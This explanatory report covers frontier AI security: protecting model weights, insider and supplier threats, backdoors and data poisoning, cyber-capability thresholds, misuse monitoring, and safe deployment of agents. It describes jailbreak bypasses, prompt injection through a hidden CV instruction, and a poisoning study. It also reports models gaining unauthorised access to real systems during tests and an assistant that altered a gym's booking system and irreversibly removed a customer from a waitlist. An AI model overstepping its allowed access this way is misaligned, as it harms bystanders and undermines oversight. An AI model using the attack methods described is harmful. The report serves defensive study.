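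It would put the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated areas inside a larger network that has no outside connection. Each enclave must fit within one facility and run only tested, cryptographically signed code. The rooms need shielding against radio emissions and interlocking doors that stop one person from following another in. AI models can still write and run experiments elsewhere on the isolated network.

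### Access and hardware

To control access to a model's weights, a developer must know where every copy is. In a talk titled *Security*, the task force's director said developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. SL2 requires developers to move these copies to servers and log every sensitive interaction. At SL3, authorised users can access the weights only through restricted software, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person.

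RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought so large a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces ease this conflict by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy its weights.

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model. An attacker who controls the host computer may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this. A separate system releases the decryption key only after the chip provides proof of its identity and of the software it is running. The chip then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read, and encrypts any results before they leave that area.

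The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth among all AI security priorities, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Current chips do not meet the requirements of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues note that the protections in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend partly on the host's main processor, and that commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attack. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would reveal alone. Changing a chip takes years, so developers have to tell manufacturers what they need long before they buy.

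### Limits on outgoing data

RAND's SL4 and the SL5 draft both call for hardware that limits how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored. The limit should hold even if an attacker has defeated every other defence undetected.

Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, and the hardware limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the whole model would take 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 days, even if the thief used the entire limit. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second, it would take about 13 minutes.

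This works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave for legitimate reasons, an assumption that Thiergart and colleagues state. It may not hold for a public chatbot. A service that sends 100 million people 10 kilobytes of text each per day, roughly 1,600 words, sends out 1 terabyte a day, and a cap loose enough for that traffic would no longer slow a thief by months. The cap therefore suits models that a company uses internally. The draft also suggests sending out less data, for instance by deleting a model's intermediate reasoning and passing on only its answer.

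An attacker inside the enclave may also be able to shrink the file by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, with some loss of accuracy. This would reduce a terabyte to 250 gigabytes and the copying time to 25 days. Four exits with separate 10-gigabyte allowances would shorten the copying time by the same amount, so the cap has to apply to their total. The cap doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, and under the draft, large transfers between enclaves need physical media. Nor does the cap prevent distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model to imitate the original's answers without access to its weights.

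A patient intruder can wait a hundred days for a copy. RAND notes that most advanced attackers stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, so the developer still needs monitoring that can catch the copying while it is under way. But the delay also makes the stolen copy less valuable. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months on cyber tasks, so a thief who waits more than three months will have lost much of that lead. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such caps. Some called them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Based on the arithmetic, both groups could be right about different models.

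### Insiders

Insiders already have access that outside attackers would have to gain. SL3 includes a programme that brings together warning signs from security, personnel and legal staff, and regular searches of the premises for unauthorised devices. The stricter SL5 draft sorts staff into five tiers, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each successive tier. It also requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is in the most sensitive areas. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to counter a hostile state, and leave open whether governments would have to help.

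A case at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why searches matter. According to the Justice Department's account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room on or about 30 September. The company determined that somebody had wrapped the device in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier, and that its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors say that an engineer who had worked there since July 2025 had no authority to enter the room, yet appeared on camera near it on several dates. They allege that he went in on 5 October and seemed to look behind the television. The same day, security staff found a similar device in a bag that held his wallet and identification.

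The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October over a listening device found in a company conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), officials believe he wanted to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* reports that OpenAI told the FBI about the device and dismissed him. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty, and no court has decided the case.

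If the allegations are true, the room's access controls failed, but a search found the microphone within days. Prosecutors also say that he had used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Such queries are ordinary, so a monitoring programme would have to connect them with his presence near a room he could not use. A programme sensitive enough to do that would also flag many innocent employees. TechSpot reported in October that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. But a microphone in that room could have exposed the company's plans and methods, and limits on outgoing network data cannot prevent that.

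### Suppliers

A developer's suppliers include chip makers, cloud companies, open-source programmers and the firms behind its payroll and sales software. At SL3, RAND recommends that the developer secure this whole chain, including the air conditioners. This means keeping a list of suppliers ranked by the harm each could do, writing security requirements into contracts, and making suppliers pass those requirements on to their own subcontractors. The SL5 draft adds physical inspection of critical hardware and tests of sample AI chips before the developer accepts a delivery.

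Business software is easy to overlook because it doesn't hold model weights. In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents found routes into the company's sales, personnel and IT systems. Cathedral said it had reached salary records and internal messages.

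Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), from the automated news digest AiSeek, also reports Anthropic's statement that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

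Each company benefits from its own version, since a security start-up gains from a dramatic result and Anthropic had customers to reassure. But they agree that outsiders entered through a supplier's product. Anthropic says that nobody reached weights, source code or customers' conversations with its models. If so, the separation between its business network and its models worked. The exposed data could still help a thief, because salary records and internal messages show who has access to what and who might be open to a bribe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect algorithmic insights to appear in internal messages, among other places.

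A supplier's mistake can also let a model out of its test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models reached the internet because an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic said the incidents reflected both a failure of its operational security and faults in the models' behaviour. A developer that sends a dangerous model to an outside tester should therefore check the tester's network before testing begins.

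### Testing the controls

An attacker needs only one neglected route, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on an old server. At SL3 and above, RAND expects the developer to hire an elite outside team, give it access to designs and code, and have it act as both an outsider and a dishonest employee. At SL4, the testers also try to extract the weights, by hand and with automated tools. The test should also cover business systems, since Cathedral's agents began there.

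There is no common standard for how hard the testers should try. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for top-tier tests as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security. Irregular sells both these tests and audits, but the recommendation still makes sense because a developer learns very little when a weak team finds no problems.

### Integrity

A model has integrity if nobody has made hidden or unauthorised changes to it. Keeping a model secret does not guarantee its integrity, and integrity matters even for open-weight models, whose users need to know that their copy is genuine.

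Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in ordinary performance tests, but subversion is harder to detect. They describe three forms of subversion. A model may have a consistent political slant, which standard evaluations should catch. It may have a backdoor, which leaves its behavior normal until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, when it might start writing insecure code. In the most serious form, a secret loyalty, the model acts in the attacker's interests in many situations without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne thought models could not yet do this but might soon be able to.

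Backdoors already work, and attackers usually plant them by poisoning, which means slipping harmful examples into the training data. In an experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, Souly and colleagues found that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The number stayed about the same as the models grew, so an attacker does not need to control a fixed share of a growing dataset. But the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model was far smaller than a frontier model, so the result does not show that 250 documents could give a frontier model a secret loyalty.

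In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance, *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to record where their data comes from, restrict who can change it and use digital signatures to authenticate trusted revisions. It also recommends keeping a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. The hash lets a developer detect whether an attacker has replaced a web page between the day somebody selected it for a dataset and the day the developer downloads it.

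A developer can find any later change to a deployed model's weights by comparing their hash with that of the original. This comparison cannot reveal poisoned training data, because both copies were affected by it. The SL5 draft therefore calls for holding all outside data in a separate area for automated screening and having people review what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

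Because no single check is reliable, Banerjee and Aarne propose four together:

- securing the systems on which the developer trains and runs models
- auditing the training data
- examining the finished model, both through its answers and through its weights
- monitoring the model in use and blocking harmful actions, on the assumption that the earlier checks may have missed something

They want NIST to turn these into voluntary frameworks with technical guidance, because no standard for model integrity is comparable to RAND's security levels for protecting weights. They also want US intelligence agencies to test developers' infrastructure, and private firms to test frontier models by trying to poison them. These tests would be especially useful because a standard written now would have to recommend detection methods of unknown reliability.

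### What the highest levels cost

The lower levels mostly require good ordinary security, which a frontier developer has little excuse for lacking. SL4 and SL5 change how researchers work. Researchers couldn't write a few lines of code and run them immediately inside a weight enclave, because all code must first be tested and signed. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, since the enclaves may not connect to each other by network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting algorithmic insights at these levels could also mean restricting remote work, travel and communication.

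The benefit of these restrictions depends on the model. If rivals or open-weight developers will match it within six months, even a perfect defence preserves the company's lead for at most that long, and few companies would accept such restrictions in return. A model that can do AI research by itself is different because a thief could use it to build better models. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider this case. They expect the company to earn more from using such a model for its own research than from selling access to customers, which would also make the model cheaper to isolate.

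A company that slows its own research to protect its models bears the whole burden, while the public shares the benefit. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* therefore proposes a national effort, and Gekker and colleagues argue for public investment in measures that no single company could justify commercially.

The task force's compromise is to build the parts that take longest early and impose the daily restrictions only when a model warrants them, within six months of the decision. This seems sensible, because nobody can add shielding to a finished data centre or features to a finished chip at short notice. The weak point is the six-month period, because the length of cyber tasks that models can complete more than doubles in that time at the pace AISI estimated in February 2026. A developer that waits until tests show a model to be dangerous would have to protect it with inadequate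 defences for half a year, so the decision has to be based on a forecast made before the model exists.

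## How developers keep capable models from being used in attacks

Attackers can use a model without stealing it if the developer sells access. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and the developer has to decide whether the model should answer. To decide, the developer needs to know what the model can do, which abilities to restrict, who has a good reason to use them, and what its customers are doing.

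### Measuring capability

Written questions about malware or network protocols are the easiest test to run, but a model can answer them correctly and still fail at an attack. In practical tests, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program or work through a cyber range such as AISI's. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends open-ended tasks that cover every stage of an attack, so that one class of threat does not dominate the results.

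Developers should run these tests with the model's safeguards switched off. Otherwise a refusal looks like inability, and anyone who gets around the refusal gains abilities that nobody has measured. Johnson, a reporter at CyberScoop, describes one such test, in which a Claude Opus model tried to develop exploits for the Firefox browser. It produced a complete working exploit 8.8% of the time and a partial one 68.8% of the time.

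Anthropic's strongest model comes in two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos is the same model with fewer safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. Because these flaws were already public, some may have been in the model's training data, so the score could overstate how well it finds new ones. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox and works closely with Anthropic, gave better evidence. He said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's results in searching for new flaws.

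Safeguards need to be tested against people who are trying to evade them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the model made no progress on the company's offensive tasks with safeguards on, but nobody in those tests was trying to get around them. Outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a brief testing window. Getting past the safeguards therefore seems to take a lot of time and resources, but Anthropic thinks that preventing it completely is probably impossible.

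### Setting a threshold

With a capability threshold, a developer commits to a response before it faces commercial pressure to release a particular model. The table lists OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds, as Jackson and colleagues recorded them in January 2026, and Anthropic's arrangement.

| Developer and document | Level | What a model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 | High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities |
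| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 | Critical | Create working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework v3.0 | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Several tiers | Tiers take account of novelty, persistence and degree of automation |

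OpenAI defines its thresholds by what the model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by how much harm the model's help would add. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what the public cares about but harder to test, because a laboratory can't observe expected harm.

Anthropic's main safety policy once included cyberattacks in its list of concerning abilities. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research. Anthropic now assesses cyber offence in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet California's law. That framework is binding in California, while the scaling policy is voluntary. In the scaling policy, Anthropic declines to commit to its own industry-wide recommendations unless competitors do the same, arguing that the developers with the weakest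 protections would otherwise set the pace.

Jackson and colleagues criticise the vague wording of many thresholds. For example, evaluators could disagree about whether the range that GPT-6.2 Astra solved in AISI's December test was "reasonably hardened", because it had extra security controls but no security team. "Enough" help is just as open to interpretation unless the developer specifies what it compares the model with.

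Some companies have used numbers in their risk thresholds. The AI start-up Magic sets its threshold at a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker pays to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Meta's framework refers to flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. OpenAI's 2023 draft proposed acting when a model more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company later dropped the figure for reasons that are not public.

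### Building a threshold from evidence

Jackson and colleagues would replace the yes-or-no threshold with a probability, calculated with a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables. Each variable has a few possible states, and each link shows how one variable changes the odds of another. The developer starts with the harm it wants to prevent and breaks it down into variables it can measure or ask experts to estimate. When new test results or incidents arrive, the network updates every probability that depends on them.

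One example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or get people to open malicious files. AI can make these messages more realistic and better targeted, automate the work, and increase the volume. In one experiment, AI-run phishing persuaded 54% of recipients to click, about as many as human experts did, while conventional phishing persuaded 12%. Since the AI only matched the experts, its main benefit to attackers may be that they no longer need to pay experts. In another experiment, researchers used a model to build basic phishing pages in 29 seconds on average, though it succeeded in fewer than a third of attempts.

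The evidence that AI has increased the number of phishing attacks is weaker. The Anti-Phishing Working Group counted 274,681 attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. But ChatGPT was released almost halfway through that period, so AI can explain only part of the increase.

A small network with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose experts estimate a 40% chance that a new model writes phishing messages as well as a professional. If it does, they expect a 50% chance that successful attacks double within a year, and if it doesn't, a 10% chance. The overall probability is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%. After testing the model, they raise the 40% to 90%, and the overall probability becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 46%. A developer that had set its limit at 30% now has to act. If it can add a safeguard that cuts the 50% to 25%, the overall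 probability falls to 23.5%, and the developer can release the model.

The result depends heavily on the 50% and the 10%, and there may be little data for either. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that experts often disagree about these risks, and that industry reports may exaggerate phishing to increase demand for security products. They also consider the choice of limit a question for society that statistics cannot settle. But a developer using the network has to write down its guesses, which lets outsiders see which guess matters most. For now, the network is probably more useful for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether to release a model.

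### Choosing who gets access

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the developer can still release it to people it trusts. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that protect widely used software and infrastructure. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts the initial group at about 50 partners, including large technology, cloud, security and financial firms. In June Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

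How much time this gave the partners depends on other developers' progress. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, anyone could download a similarly capable model between August and November. The partners had longer if open-weight models were slower to match the spring jump in capability.

Starting with large suppliers makes sense because fixing one flaw protects all of a product's users. The town council with the old mail server benefits if its supplier is a partner and the council installs the patch. But the approach does little for organisations that write their own software, or for volunteers who maintain open-source code outside the programme. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups through Glasswing, and in August it added a $35 million fund of credits for using its models. The credits pay for finding flaws and drafting patches, but maintainers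 still need time to review them.

A developer can also give defenders a model's results without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that searches a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask the underlying model for an exploit, and a person has to approve each patch. This looks like the best compromise for most defenders, who want flaws fixed and don't need to attack anything. It doesn't suit penetration testers, who have to show that a flaw is exploitable. For such work, organisations can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which had expanded to cover Mythos by November, according to Pogorelec.

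The developer still decides who counts as a defender. A well-known bank can easily prove its identity, but an independent researcher in a country with few Glasswing members may struggle to do so, even if their work is good. An approved organisation can also have a dishonest employee or have its password stolen, so the developer has to keep monitoring those it has vetted.

### Government access before release

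The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* summarises an executive order, signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026, that gives the US government a way to examine powerful models early. Agencies are to measure models' cyber capabilities with classified benchmarks and use the results to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can then choose to give the government limited access before release and work with it to select trusted early users. The order rules out any mandatory licence or advance approval, and sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

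Classifying the benchmarks stops developers from training their models to pass them and keeps attackers from learning what the government can measure, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the benchmarks are sound. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but this applies only after a crime has been committed.

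The voluntary approach was tested within ten days. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them anywhere. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

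About 100 cybersecurity leaders called for the government to reverse its ban on Fable 5. They argued that the ban deprived defenders of the model while GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, took its place (Stan 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Anthropic said that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the ban withheld little capability from attackers. But the government had to act on a report that a three-day-old model's safeguards had failed, and it took two weeks to establish how serious the failure was.

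The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June. The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong.

In a client alert on the order, Rubin, Gass and colleagues give 1 August as the deadline for agencies to design the voluntary framework. As its part of the arrangement, Anthropic has publicly promised the government early access to any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. It has also promised to report serious jailbreaks promptly, and said in August that it was expanding Glasswing in collaboration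 with the government. These are one company's promises, and the June controls show that the government can stop a release even without a licensing system.

### Monitoring use

Many cyber requests are dual use, meaning that the same answer can help an attacker or a defender. The wording often doesn't show which of them is asking. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2025 extortion campaign against 17 organisations in which the attacker gave the AI a false cover story. Anthropic therefore sorts requests mainly by how much they would help each side. Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that read both requests and answers, apply the following policy to Fable 5.

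| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of physical equipment, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
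| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, reading logs, responding to incidents | Allow |

Phishing that delivers malware falls under prohibited use, but these classifiers don't cover ordinary fraud. Anthropic handles some neighbouring topics with separate ones.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when malicious use is rare. If 1 in 10,000 of 10 million sessions is malicious, there are 1,000 malicious sessions and 9,999,000 innocent ones. A detector that catches 95% of the malicious sessions flags 950 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the innocent sessions, it adds about 50,000 false alarms, so just under 2% of its roughly 51,000 flags are correct.

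Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged customer. Closing 51,000 accounts to stop 950 misuses would be indefensible. Fable 5 instead passes a flagged request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and tells the customer. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions. In the example, 5% would be 500,000 sessions, of which at most 1,000, or 0.2%, could be malicious. Anthropic can accept this rate because most of those customers still get a useful answer. Pogorelec reports about 60% fewer cyber blocks in early tests of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the newer safeguards are equally robust.

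Stronger penalties need a second review. In October 2024 Anthropic outlined a system in which a lightweight model scans everything, a more capable one examines whatever looks suspicious, and people handle the difficult cases. If the second stage keeps 90% of the true alarms from the example and dismisses 98% of the false ones, 855 malicious sessions and about 1,000 innocent ones remain flagged, so 46% of the flags are correct. Human reviewers have fewer than 2,000 cases to read instead of 51,000. However, the second stage also dismisses 95 malicious sessions that the first stage had caught, in addition to the 50 that the first stage missed.

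Two-stage screening works only if the stages make different mistakes. A cover story that gets past a small model may also get past a larger one with similar training, and both may flag a penetration tester's legitimate session as an attack.

Reviewing an account's sessions together gives the developer more information than reviewing each one alone. If false alarms were independent, an innocent customer with 20 sessions would have about a 1 in 7,500 chance of three or more flags, while an attacker with 20 sessions would almost certainly have more than three. In practice, false alarms would not be independent because the same security professionals would trigger them repeatedly, which is another reason to verify those customers in advance. Reviewing sessions together also requires the developer to store them. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business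 customers' data, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. An attacker can spread requests over a longer period, but extending storage would mean keeping more of innocent customers' data.

### Acting on abuse

A developer's response to suspected misuse should match the strength of the evidence. A single flag justifies blocking a request or passing it to a weaker model. A pattern that a person has reviewed can justify suspending the account. If an attack is in progress, the developer should also warn the victims and the authorities. The developer also has to repair whatever weakness the attacker used, or the same person could return under another name and use it again.

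Not every bypass is an emergency, and the events of June showed how costly it is to have no agreed way of telling them apart. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A jailbreak scores higher if it:

- takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have
- works for more kinds of attack
- takes less effort to turn into a working attack
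- is easier for others to discover

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak offers attackers nothing new, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

The company's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious. Today it would score 0, since every scanner can detect Log4Shell. Scoring jailbreaks against existing tools is reasonable for deciding which to fix first, but it becomes risky when the comparison is with other AI models. Jackson and colleagues warn that if each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, developers can gradually accept a level of danger they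 would have rejected at the start. A fixed comparison, such as with what an attacker could do without any AI, would guard against this.

### Where the controls stop

None of these measures works on a model that anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a developer cannot recall published weights, and that users can cheaply retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Licence terms that forbid misuse are hard to enforce. The paper proposes that developers release weights in tiers, moving to the next tier only after showing that the model is safe enough for it. This would help if every leading developer took part, but the paper notes that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly.

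Supporters of access controls can reply that even a temporary delay is useful, because defenders can repair the flaws found with the closed model in the months before an open one catches up. But the delay helps only if the flaws are patched in time. A flaw that is still unpatched when an equivalent model becomes downloadable is as dangerous as it would have been without the controls.

Attackers can also divide a job among several providers, as in the Mexican case, and each part may look harmless by itself. Companies can share signs of abuse, and a developer can also act alone. Many models can do most steps of an attack, so refusing to help with those achieves little. The developer can concentrate on refusing the few steps that only its own model can do, such as finding a very obscure flaw, because the attacker can't get that help elsewhere. Anthropic draws its line for vulnerability finding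 in roughly this way. Fewer steps will qualify as other models improve, and this approach won't stop an attack made entirely of steps that many models can do.

The hardest problem is that safeguards also obstruct defenders, because security teams need to attack their own systems to find weaknesses. When Fable refuses to develop an exploit, a criminal can turn to an open-weight model, while a law-abiding tester may have to wait for approval. Verification, tools that return only patches, and the fall in false alarms all reduce this burden on testers. Removing the safeguards for everyone would give testers immediate access, but it would also give attackers the strongest available model. Restriction is therefore easier to justify for abilities that no open model has yet, provided that approval takes days rather than months.

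## How organisations deploy AI systems and agents safely

A developer's safeguards cover everyone who uses a model, but only the deployer knows what an agent can reach inside its own organisation. Somebody there has to approve the agent, often the head of security or of the department that wants it. The most detailed official guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA, which co-wrote it, announced it on 1 May.

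The guide extends a series that began in April 2024 with *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from the NSA and partner agencies. That document advised organisations running AI systems developed by others, mainly on protecting the servers, interfaces and weights. Joint guidance on data followed in May 2025 and on industrial control systems in December 2025. The 2026 guide lists the 2024 document as further reading and does not replace it, so a deployer still needs the earlier measures for the machines an agent runs on. Its main addition is guidance on the harm an agent can do with access the organisation gave it.

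### Five classes of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five classes.

| Class | What can go wrong | Example from the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its credentials | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up, or connects parts that should be separate | An attacker takes over a scheduling component and moves on to billing and refunds |
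| Behaviour | The agent reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | An error or a compromise spreads between connected agents and tools | One agent invents an answer and the next accepts it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out which component caused a result | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment and keep separate logs |

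A case that ABC News reported in August 2026 is an example of the behaviour class. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), a user asked an AI assistant only for a booking, but it altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

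ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to extend their access and independence in stages. They also suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping a low-value process. Taken literally, the limit on tasks rules out an agent that pays invoices. But much of that work is reading and matching documents, which is low-risk as long as something other than the agent controls the money.

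### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

Language models do not separate instructions from data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the email that the agent is reading all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and the model predicts what comes next. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may obey. Developers can train a model to give less weight to such text, or mark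 which parts are data, but these measures only reduce the chance that the model obeys.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program that a less trusted person tricks into using its powers for them. He therefore recommends that when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that two software developers worked out on social media. A stranger who emails a company has no right to make payments, so an agent that has just read the email shouldn't have that right either.

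### How well the defences work

The newest models resist prompt injection much better than earlier ones, but the published success rates measure different things. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a 0.5% success rate is a problem if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would give a 63% chance of at least one success. However, the competitors could see the conversation they were attacking, which a real attacker usually can't.

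*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, measures resistance by scenario rather than by attempt. AI attackers made up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios, while three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) each did so in one. The researchers had switched off Gemini's defences outside the model. They also had the attackers aim for harmless but irrelevant actions, so a model that refuses obviously harmful actions might do better in practice.

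The strength of the attacker also made a large difference, which is more worrying for an approver. Limited to 150 attempts, three weaker Gemini models never got past Gemini 4 Argon, but a second copy of Argon succeeded in 13 scenarios. An agent that passes a test this year may fail once attackers have a better model, even if nobody changes the agent. Choosing a more capable model doesn't reliably fix this. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models over 41,824 attack runs and found that greater capability did not by itself make a model robust.

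Deployers can add filters that look for malicious instructions in what the agent reads. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, first against a fixed set of attacks and then against attacks that an AI had revised a few times based on which ones worked. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
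|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

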